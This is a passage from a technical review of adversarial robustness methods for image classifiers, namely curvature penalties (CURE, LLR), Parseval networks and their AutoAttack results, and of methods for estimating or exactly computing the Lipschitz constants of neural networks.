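Flatness could be the reason that adversarial training works or only a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a penalty that acts on curvature alone and called it CURE, for curvature regularisation. The natural quantity to penalise is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each direction needs a backward pass, so averaging over many would take too long. Since the gradient tends to point where the loss bends most, CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

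minimise over θ the average of [ ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ]

A loss with the same steep slope everywhere would incur no penalty at all.

They set h to 1.5 after a short warm-up. They describe the pixel values as running from 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would move each of the 3,072 values by only 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h moves each value by 6.9/255, nearly the full attack radius. The larger step is more plausible, because they wanted to measure how the gradient changes across a neighbourhood, not at a point.

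CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning from an ordinary network, and the penalty takes two backward passes to compute, compared with around ten for a strong attack. Those two passes don't include the double backpropagation in the weight update. In the experiments in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than standard training.

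The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues' earlier published results, so the training recipes differ.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
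| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results comparable, though CURE trails adversarial training by 7.4 and 4.4 points. They suggest that higher-order effects or badly tuned settings explain the difference. On SVHN at a radius of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%.

They also checked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. The curvature profile after CURE closely resembled the one after adversarial fine-tuning, and curvature fell in all directions even though the penalty covers just one. This is good evidence that low curvature produces much of the robustness of adversarial training, but curvature may not be the only cause, because penalising it can also shrink the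 gradient.

### LLR

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ(ε) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g · δ |

γ(ε) is the two-sided version of ω(ε) from the previous section. When wide residual networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with one or two steps, γ(8/255) was on the order of 10 during training, and the finished networks had 0% accuracy under the strongest attack. With 4, 8 or 16 steps, γ(8/255) was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training against a weak attack seems to produce a jagged loss surface on which short gradient searches fail.

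Adding and subtracting g · δ gives the inequality behind the method:

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | g · δ | + γ(ε)

An attack can therefore do little if the slope and the departure from linearity are both small. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both. If δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, training minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε) + μ · | g · δ* |

Like adversarial training, LLR uses gradient steps to search for δ*. It needs fewer of them because the penalty removes the jaggedness that makes short searches fail. With two steps and only the γ term, an LLR network on CIFAR-10 reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training gave 0%. One step was too few even for LLR, which reached only 1.6%.

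It may seem odd that penalising γ alone works, since a loss can be linear and steep. Qin and colleagues show that cross-entropy largely rules this out. If p is the predicted probability of the correct class, then

| g · δ | ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ(ε) + e) )

where e is the error of a quadratic model of the loss. Cross-entropy is curved as a function of the scores, so it stays nearly linear over the ball only if the scores barely move relative to one another. For p = 0.8, γ = 0.02 and negligible e, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.22. The bound is useless where p is close to zero, that is, on images that the network gets confidently wrong. This also helps to explain why CURE works without a gradient term. The term still helps in practice, since removing it lowered LLR's robust accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet.

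The main ImageNet experiment used a 152-layer residual network at 4/255, with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Training | Inner steps | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial, with denoising layers | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |

On ImageNet, training on 128 TPU v3 cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, LLR used 10 or 15 inner steps, so the published results show a time saving only on ImageNet.

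Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 ImageNet images, with an attack that raises the score of whichever wrong class is closest to winning. They left out their strongest attack, which tries every wrong class in turn, because they estimated it would take days on 50 GPUs with ImageNet's thousand classes. Leaving it out probably didn't favour LLR over adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, switching to the strongest attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%, and LLR's only from 55.0% to 52.8%.

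LLR had no advantage at a radius of 16/255. It correctly classified 6.1% of attacked images and 51.2% of clean ones, while adversarial training achieved 6.3% and 64.1%. Attacks at that radius could remove whole objects from a picture, such as the kerbs beside a bobsled, and Qin and colleagues doubt that 16/255 is a sensible test.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to hold the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer to 1. Their starting point is that an l2 attack of length ε can raise the cross-entropy loss by at most √2 · L · ε, where L is the constant of the network. Computing the largest singular value of every weight matrix W at each training step would take too long, so they push all the singular values towards 1 with the penalty

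(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. (They want the rows of W to be perpendicular and of length 1, which strictly calls for WWᵀ instead. The two penalties differ by a constant, so their gradients are the same.)

After each ordinary training step, the algorithm takes one gradient step on this penalty:

W ← (1 + β) · W − β · WWᵀW

This update changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 shrink, values below 1 grow, and values equal to 1 stay fixed. For large fully connected layers, updating a random 30% of the rows at each step worked well.

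Exact orthogonalisation would set every singular value to 1. The update with β = ½ is the first-order approximation to it, and would move a singular value of 1.1 to 0.98. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR, which moves 1.1 only to 1.09993. They chose a single small step because running the penalty to convergence takes a lot of computation and could undo what the training step had learned. The correction therefore accumulates gradually, halving a small deviation from 1 in about 1,150 steps, or three epochs at their batch size.

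Meanwhile, the training loss keeps pushing the singular values away from 1. If each training step raises a singular value by 0.0001, the value settles at about 1.14, where the correction cancels the increase. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1, but this doesn't guarantee that none exceed 1. If each of 28 layers has a largest singular value of 1.05, the layer-wise bound for the network is 3.9, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor. Multiplying the actual norms computed after training would give a valid bound, but the method doesn't fix its size in advance.

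Layers that add branches need a separate constraint, because the branches' Lipschitz constants add up. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. After each training step, the algorithm moves the learned weights to the nearest allowed values. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, become 0.6 and 0.4. The last layer is constrained only by ordinary weight decay, so the network can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, which adds no robustness.

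### What the Parseval experiments tested

Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one l-infinity step. They measured the attack's size as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. At 40 dB, the perturbation's l2 norm is 1% of the image's, and at 33 dB it is 2.2%.

| Training | Clean | SNR 45 | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
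|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 86.0% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary, half the images attacked | 95.5% | 88.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval, half the images attacked | 96.1% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Without training on attacked images, the Parseval network gains up to five points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 at SNR 40, it gains almost 11 points, from 44.6% to 55.4%. One-step adversarial training helps far more at SNR 33, and adding Parseval constraints to it makes little difference on CIFAR-10.

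These tests are weak evidence of robustness. The perturbations are small, since for an image with typical pixel values around 0.5, SNR 33 corresponds to a shift of about 3/255 per value. More importantly, FGSM can badly overstate robustness. The undefended network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fell from 38.0% accuracy under FGSM to 0.2% when the attack took 20 steps. An undefended network that scores 67.2% under FGSM could well score close to zero under PGD, and the experiments don't rule this out for the Parseval network either. The norms also don't match, because the constraints limit the l2 constant but the attack is an l-infinity one. Cisse and colleagues reported no certified accuracy.

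The Parseval constraints slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised it by about one point on CIFAR-100, whereas strictly Lipschitz-bounded networks usually lose accuracy. In fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer, 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer lay in about 10 dimensions for an ordinary network and more than 1,100 for the Parseval network. Cisse and colleagues interpret this as better use of capacity. But the constraints are soft and don't apply to the last layer, so these results don't show that a strict bound would be harmless.

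### Results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack came out in 2020, after all three methods. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, applied it to 49 published networks and, for 13 of them, measured accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure. The table compares the best CIFAR-10 network from each method.

| Method | What training controls | Where | Extra work | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
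|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Loss under attack | Around each training image | About 10 backward passes | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| CURE | Change in the gradient along one direction | Around each training image | 2 backward passes, plus differentiating them | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | Departure from linearity, and slope | Around each training image | 2 search steps on ImageNet, 10 to 15 on CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 52.8% |
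| Parseval | Norm of each hidden layer | Whole input space | One matrix update per layer | 69.1% (one-step attack, about 3/255) | Not tested |

LLR was the only one of the 49 networks whose robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower, although Qin and colleagues had originally tested it with an attack that took far more computation. CURE lost 2.9 points on the wide network and 2.6 on the smaller one, probably because of the loss function in the original test rather than masked gradients. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left the wide CURE network at 41.7%, almost exactly the published figure, and the drop came from attacks that target specific wrong classes. CURE is therefore a real defence, but 5.5 points weaker than adversarial training.

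The comparison in the table still favours LLR, because its network is newer and uses a smooth activation. When Qin and colleagues retrained the rivals on LLR's architecture and activation, accuracy under the strongest attack was 52.8% for LLR, 50.5% for TRADES, 49.8% for adversarial training and 45.5% for CURE. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network has since scored slightly higher than LLR under AutoAttack. LLR's lasting contribution is more likely to be its use of fewer search steps than its accuracy.

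### Curvature penalties in recent robust training

Most recent curvature penalties are added to single-step adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that shortly before this collapse, the training attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it, which can't happen where the loss is close to linear. The paper proposes penalising these cases directly, which adds almost no computation.

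*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a linearity penalty much like LLR's. ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids gradients inside the penalty altogether. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, the method draws two random points a and b in the ball around an image, picks a point a fraction α of the way from a to b, and penalises

( ℓ(point) − (1 − α) · ℓ(a) − α · ℓ(b) )²

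This penalty is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. If the loss has constant curvature C along the segment and the points are a distance d apart, it equals (½ · C · α(1 − α) · d²)², so it penalises the square of the curvature. Computing it takes three forward passes and no double backpropagation. According to *SORA*, ELLE prevents the collapse even at large radii and in long training runs, but too large a penalty weight can make the network's weights overflow.

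*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the study of single-step norms from the previous section, questions whether linearity is necessary. It reports that the loss around images becomes convex during training, even in ReLU networks. A convex function on a ball reaches its maximum at the edge, so an attack that always takes a full-size step searches in the right place. But a single gradient step may not find the worst point on that edge.

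A network's activations also affect its curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activations with low curvature greatly reduce the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. However, Yu and colleagues found an intermediate range of curvature to be best. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposes a penalty based on how quickly the input derivatives grow from one order to the next, but has tested it only on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset.

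As Brau and colleagues explain, the most common design is now to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. This removes the uncertainty in the Parseval update. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a provable global bound on curvature from the bounds of the individual layers and uses it as a training penalty. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz in l2, this bound simplifies to the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

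## Why multiplying layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant

The product of the layer norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if every layer can stretch the same input change by the maximum its norm allows, and in most networks no such change exists.

The matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and diag(0.5, 2) does the opposite. Their composition is the identity, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the norm product is 4. Five such pairs also compose to the identity, with a norm product of 4⁵ = 1,024. With a ReLU after each layer, the network returns max(0, x) for each coordinate, which still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the norm product is still 1,024. For the image with a margin of 0.3 discussed earlier, using this norm product instead of the true constant shrinks the certified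 radius from 0.212 to 0.0002.

### Misaligned directions and switched-off units

Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches most and a matching output direction (its first right and left singular vectors). The product of two linear layers' norms equals their combined Lipschitz constant only if the output direction of the first layer is the input direction of the second. In the example above, these two directions are at right angles.

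ReLUs make the bound looser even when the directions match. Take a network that copies x and −x into two ReLUs and then subtracts the second output from the first. Both layers have norm √2, and their directions match. Without the ReLUs, the network would return 2x, and the norm product of 2 would be correct. With them, at most one unit is on for any x, so the network returns x and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

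Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how the two effects combine. In a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K, the constant is the largest value, over all inputs, of

‖W_K · D_{K−1} · W_{K−1} · … · D₁ · W₁‖

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Suppose that each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and that these directions are random. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so without ReLUs nearly all the stretch would disappear. A ReLU layer can recover some of it by keeping only the coordinates where the two directions have the same sign. This raises their overlap from about 0 to at most 1/π, or 0.32. Every ReLU layer then reduces the constant by a factor of at least π compared with the norm product. With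 five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, the norm product is at least π⁴, or about 97, times too large.

Real layers are less extreme, because they stretch several directions strongly. If a layer stretches every direction equally, its strongest stretch always includes the direction that the next layer stretches most. Engineers later used this idea to design orthogonal layers that keep the bound tight. But any overestimate still multiplies from layer to layer. A factor of 1.5 at each of the nine junctions in a ten-layer network makes the bound about 38 times too large.

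### Residual connections

The Lipschitz constant of a residual block x + φ(x) is at most 1 plus the constant of φ, and this bound is exact only if the two branches change the output in the same direction. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block returns x/2 and has constant 0.5, but its bound is 1.5. Sixteen such blocks in sequence, the number in a 50-layer residual network, have a true constant of about 0.000015, while multiplying their bounds gives about 657.

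AutoLip, an algorithm by Scaman and Virmaux, extends the rule to any network that automatic differentiation can handle. It multiplies constants along a path and adds them where paths meet, so for a plain chain of layers it gives the norm product. For a residual block x + φ(x), it gives 1 plus the constant of φ. Sixteen blocks therefore have a bound of 4.6 if each φ has constant 0.1, but 65,536 if each has constant 1. The bound for a block is never below 1, even when φ cancels part of x and the block's true constant is smaller.

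### How large the gap is in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on a function with two inputs, few enough that a grid search over the input space comes very close to the true Lipschitz constant. They also computed SeqLip, a tighter estimate that finds the worst on-off pattern separately for each pair of neighbouring layers and multiplies the results.

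| Linear layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search | Norm product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly changes up to seven layers, but the norm product grows about ninefold. With ten layers, the norm product is more than 1,100 times too large, and SeqLip reduces it by a factor of 8. Analysing neighbouring layers in pairs therefore misses most of the overestimate. SeqLip also allows on-off patterns that no input can produce.

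For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the norm product was 4.5 million, while the steepest slope a random search found was 108. For AlexNet, the norm product was 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux left open how much these two figures overestimate AlexNet's true constant.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) bounds the Lipschitz constant of larger networks from above by the product of the layer norms and from below by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training image. In a test with two inputs and three classes, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389. A dense sample of a million points gave 144, close to the lower bound because the network was steepest near the decision boundary, where there were also training points.

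For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was around 10²⁷ even before training. In ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, the largest Jacobian norm at any of the 1.2 million training images was about 280. Khromov and Singh then looked for larger norms by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest norms, but the norms rose by less than a factor of two. They conclude that the lower bound is much closer to the constant that matters for real inputs.

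The evidence supports that conclusion only near the data. The global constant also depends on images unlike any in ImageNet, and nobody has searched those thoroughly. The 40 orders of magnitude separate a lower bound from an upper bound, and the true global constant could lie anywhere between them. But a certificate needs a small constant only around the image it covers, so a norm product this large is useless for certification wherever the global constant lies.

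### Depth, width and training time

Khromov and Singh also trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, a small dataset of digits with 40 input values each. On a log-log plot, the upper bound rose with depth at a slope of 3.33 and the lower bound at a slope of 2.03. Doubling the depth thus multiplied the upper bound by about 10 and the lower bound by about 4. The fit uses at most five depths, which is too few to distinguish a power law from exponential growth.

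Before training, the lower bound fell steeply with depth (a slope of −2.52) while the upper bound rose slightly (0.30). The gap therefore grew sevenfold each time depth doubled, compared with about 2.5-fold after training. This suggests that training partly aligns the directions that successive layers stretch most, although Khromov and Singh did not test this.

Width has a less regular effect. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the lower bound rose from 148 with 5 channels to 756 with 10, then fell to 172 with 20 and 106 with 40. The peak is close to the width at which the network has as many parameters as training images. Networks wider than that can fit the images more smoothly. The upper bound rose and fell similarly for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, but in fully connected networks on MNIST1D it rose again at the largest widths.

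The gap between the bounds can also change during training. In a network with 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper 66-fold. In one with 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper only 10-fold, so the gap narrowed. For the ResNet-50 the gap widened, and the fitted trends imply that between epochs 60 and 90 the upper bound grew about 19-fold and the lower bound by about a fifth.

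### Exact constants for small networks

For very small networks, researchers can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly and measure the overestimate directly. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, did this for networks with ReLUs and for networks with GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of units. Sorting only reorders values, so GroupSort never switches a unit off, and the overestimate in GroupSort networks comes only from misalignment between layers. Splittgerber trained both kinds of network without limiting their Lipschitz constants.

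| Training data | Hidden layers | Activation | Norm product | Exact constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value function | not stated | ReLU | 3.12 | 1.15 | 2.7 |
| Absolute value function | not stated | GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Abalone | 16, 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 1.3 |
| Abalone | 16, 16 | GroupSort | 10.41 | 4.49 | 2.3 |
| Wine quality | 12, 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 3.4 |
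| Wine quality | 12, 12 | GroupSort | 3.78 | 2.79 | 1.4 |
| Bike sharing | 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 2.9 |

The rows for the absolute value function are averages over 20 networks. Splittgerber reports an average overestimate of almost 200% for ReLU and 60% for GroupSort. The averages in the table give 171% for ReLU, so the higher figure may be an average of the individual ratios. The absolute value function has Lipschitz constant 1, and the ReLU networks learned it with a constant close to 1, but their norm products were about 3. A ReLU network whose norm product had to stay at 1 could not have learned the function.

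On the abalone data, however, GroupSort had the larger gap. Its norm product was 2.3 times too large, compared with 1.3 times for ReLU. Each figure comes from a single network, so the difference could be chance, but the GroupSort result shows that removing the ReLUs does not by itself make the bound tight.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact l2 constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. For such a network, the problem is to find the on-off pattern D that maximises ‖W₂ · D · W₁‖. They chose the two matrices so that this norm equals a quadratic function of the pattern, σᵀHσ, where σ lists the ones and zeros. Maximising such a function over a hypercube is known to be NP-hard. A network with 20 hidden units has about a million patterns to check, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰.

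Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) related the constant for l1 and l-infinity perturbations to the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two connected, which is among the hardest problems to approximate. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

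Both theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that is accurate on every ReLU network, but a fast method may still do well on the networks people train in practice.

### Semidefinite programs

The norm product relies on a weak fact about the ReLU. If the input of a unit changes by a, its output changes by some b with |b| ≤ |a|. This would also allow b = −a, which a ReLU can never do. Its slope is always between 0 and 1, so b lies between 0 and a, or equivalently

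b · (a − b) ≥ 0

LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, uses this stronger fact. It gives each unit i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and searches for the smallest γ such that

γ · ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 · Σᵢ λᵢ · bᵢ · (aᵢ − bᵢ)

for every possible set of changes. Here Δx is the change in the network's input and Δy the change in its output. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ is at most √γ · ‖Δx‖, and √γ is a valid upper bound on the l2 constant. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising γ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

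For the pair diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) with a ReLU layer in between, LipSDP gives exactly 1. For the network that computes x from two ReLUs, it gives 2, no better than the norm product. LipSDP constrains each unit separately, so its bound doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never active at the same time.

On MNIST networks, the bounds in the original paper nearly equaled the true constant. In Splittgerber's tests, LipSDP was within 0.1% of the exact value for the abalone ReLU network and within 3% for the wine GroupSort network, but almost twice the exact value for the abalone GroupSort network. Numerical failures are more serious because they can produce values below the true constant, which would make a certificate based on them wrong. One variant of LipSDP returned 1.30 for the wine ReLU network, where the exact constant was 1.74, and 5,895 for the bike sharing network,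 where it was 10,802.

The other difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every unit in the network. The computation grows with the cube of the number of rows. According to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), even a version that moves the matrix condition into the training loss needs an eigenvalue decomposition of the full matrix. For ten layers of 1,000 units, that takes on the order of 10¹² operations, about a thousand times as many as for one layer. The same paper shows that splitting the program into independent programs for each layer takes much less computation, but the answer is then exactly the product of the spectral norms, so all of LipSDP's advantage comes from treating the layers jointly.

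### Faster bounds that keep the layers linked

ECLipsE, a more recent method, solves one small semidefinite program per layer and passes a matrix that summarises the earlier layers on to the next. As *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains, its memory use does not grow with depth, and its running time grows only linearly. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small program with a formula, so it needs only about one matrix norm per layer. It starts with M₁ = I. At layer k it gives every unit the same weight,

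λₖ = 1 / ‖Wₖ · Mₖ⁻¹ · Wₖᵀ‖

and then computes the next summary as

Mₖ₊₁ = 2λₖ · I − λₖ² · Wₖ · Mₖ⁻¹ · Wₖᵀ

After the last hidden layer, the bound is the square root of ‖W · M⁻¹ · Wᵀ‖, where W is the output layer and M is the final summary. For the two diagonal matrices, λ₁ is 0.25 and M₂ is diag(0.25, 0.484), so the bound is 2.87. This is lower than the product of the layer norms, 4, but still far from the true constant, 1.

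Syed and Hu (2025) showed in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the norm product and ECLipsE-Fast are special solutions of LipSDP, and that many other solutions have simple formulas. One of their variants multiplies λₖ by a factor c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast uses c = 1, which is the best choice for a layer on its own, but the final bound also depends on the layers that follow. In the diagonal example, c = 1.88 lowers the bound from 2.87 to 2.13.

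Another variant gives each unit its own weight, one divided by the sum of the absolute values in that unit's row of Wₖ · Mₖ⁻¹ · Wₖᵀ. In the diagonal example this gives exactly 1, because each coordinate gets its own weight. That example is unusually favourable because its coordinates do not interact. It is hard to predict which formula will be tightest for a given network, so Syed and Hu combine them, and in their experiments the combination consistently improved on ECLipsE-Fast. They describe LipSDP and its variants as much less scalable than the norm product, and ECLipsE-Fast as less accurate than the variants that solve semidefinite programs.

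### Mixed-integer programs

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact l1 or l-infinity constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region. It represents each ReLU by a variable s that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Backpropagation multiplies a gradient value v by s at every ReLU, and four linear inequalities can express the product p = v · s if v is known to lie between l and u:

l · s ≤ p ≤ u · s and v − u · (1 − s) ≤ p ≤ v − l · (1 − s)

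These constraints force p = v when s = 1 and p = 0 when s = 0. A standard solver then finds the largest gradient norm over all inputs in the region and all on-off patterns they can produce. The solver takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. LipLP is a faster version that lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program and the result an upper bound.

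Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the error of other methods. One test estimated Lipschitz constants over l-infinity balls of radius 0.1, for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The other estimated them over the whole unit hypercube, for networks of similar size trained on synthetic data. FastLip, one of the methods in the table, passes intervals for each gradient value backwards through the network. SeqLip is a heuristic here because it searches only approximately for the worst activation pattern.

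| Method | Type of result | Digits, time | Digits, error | Synthetic, time | Synthetic, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| SeqLip | Heuristic | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
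| LipMIP | Exact | 69.2 s | 0% | 38.8 s | 0% |
| Largest gradient in a random sample | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |

FastLip and LipLP, which use the region, give tighter bounds than LipSDP on the small balls but much looser ones on the large hypercube, where fewer units have a fixed state. The comparison puts LipSDP and the norm product at a disadvantage, because both bound the global l2 constant and the test measures a local l-infinity constant. Sampling gradients underestimates the true value by at most 42%. This supports Khromov and Singh's trust in the lower bound, though only for networks with fewer than a hundred hidden units.

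The estimators' error also grew during training, so an estimator that looks accurate on a new network may be poor on a trained one. Jordan and Dimakis also used exact values to compare training methods on a synthetic dataset. Adversarial training with a one-step attack lowered the Lipschitz constant more than any other method they tried, while weight decay led to a higher constant than training without any penalty.

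### Branch and bound

ExLipBaB also computes the exact constant, but does so by dividing the input space. On a region where every unit stays in one state, the network is linear and its constant is the norm of a single matrix. On any other region, the algorithm computes an interval for each entry of the Jacobian and gets an upper bound by taking the norm of the matrix of largest possible absolute values. It repeatedly picks the region with the largest upper bound, splits it where one of its units changes state, and discards any region whose upper bound is below the largest constant found so far. When no region remains to split, the result is exact. If the algorithm stops early, it still gives valid upper and lower bounds.

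The method extends LipBaB, a 2021 algorithm for ReLU networks, to GroupSort, max-pooling and any other piecewise linear function. It supports all the usual norms, including l2, which LipMIP does not support. Its running time is hard to predict. It took 21 seconds on the abalone ReLU network and 6 minutes on the GroupSort counterpart. On the bike sharing network, which has only 44 hidden units, it took almost 11 hours with ReLUs and had not finished after 24 hours with GroupSort.

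The Lipschitz constant is much faster to compute over a small input region, and it can be lower there. For a GroupSort network with two hidden layers of 24 units, the global constant is 4.23 and took 377 seconds to compute. Within 0.1 of the origin in every coordinate, the constant is 3.32 and took 5 seconds. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it uses their structure.

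### Passing local bounds through the layers

For networks the size of AlexNet, the practical way to improve on the global norm product is to bound each layer only near a given image. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, start from a ball of radius ε around the image. If the first layer has local constant L₁ on that ball, its outputs stay within ε · L₁ of its output for the image, so the second layer's constant only has to hold on a ball of that radius. The same step is repeated through the last layer, and ε times the product of the local constants bounds how far the network's output can move.

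The tighter bound comes from the ReLUs. Suppose a unit's input is −1 for the image and can rise to at most 0.5 within the ball. Its output can then rise by 0.5 while its input rises by 1.5, so its local constant is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. If the input can rise only to −0.2, the unit stays off and its constant is 0. Avant and Morgansen multiply each row of the weight matrix by its unit's constant, remove the columns for previous-layer units that stay off, and take the norm of the resulting matrix.

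They applied the method to AlexNet and VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and obtained l2 bounds orders of magnitude smaller than the global norm product. The method still multiplies one norm per layer, so it removes the slack from switched-off units but not from misaligned directions. The remaining slack also enlarges the ball of inputs considered at each later layer, which makes it harder to show that units deep in the network stay off. ECLipsE-Gen-Local (2025), which supplied the certified local bounds for the network with a Jacobian penalty discussed earlier, addresses both problems by adding local information to the linked bounds of ECLipsE.

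The weights change at every training step, so any bound must be recomputed each time. Computing the norm product takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer, and each step can reuse the singular vectors from the previous one. Splittgerber therefore expects the product to remain one of the most common ways to control the Lipschitz constant during training, even though it overestimates the constant.

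## Why norm-bounded ReLU networks lose expressive power, and which activations restore it

Limiting the product of the weight norms during training rules out some functions whose true Lipschitz constant is well within the limit. For networks of linear layers and ReLUs, the absolute value is one such function.

### The absolute value function

Two ReLUs compute the absolute value exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

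The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), so its weight matrix is the column (1, −1)ᵀ. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs, so its matrix is the row (1, 1). Both matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. In the l-infinity norm, the column has norm 1 and the row has norm 2, so the product is again 2.

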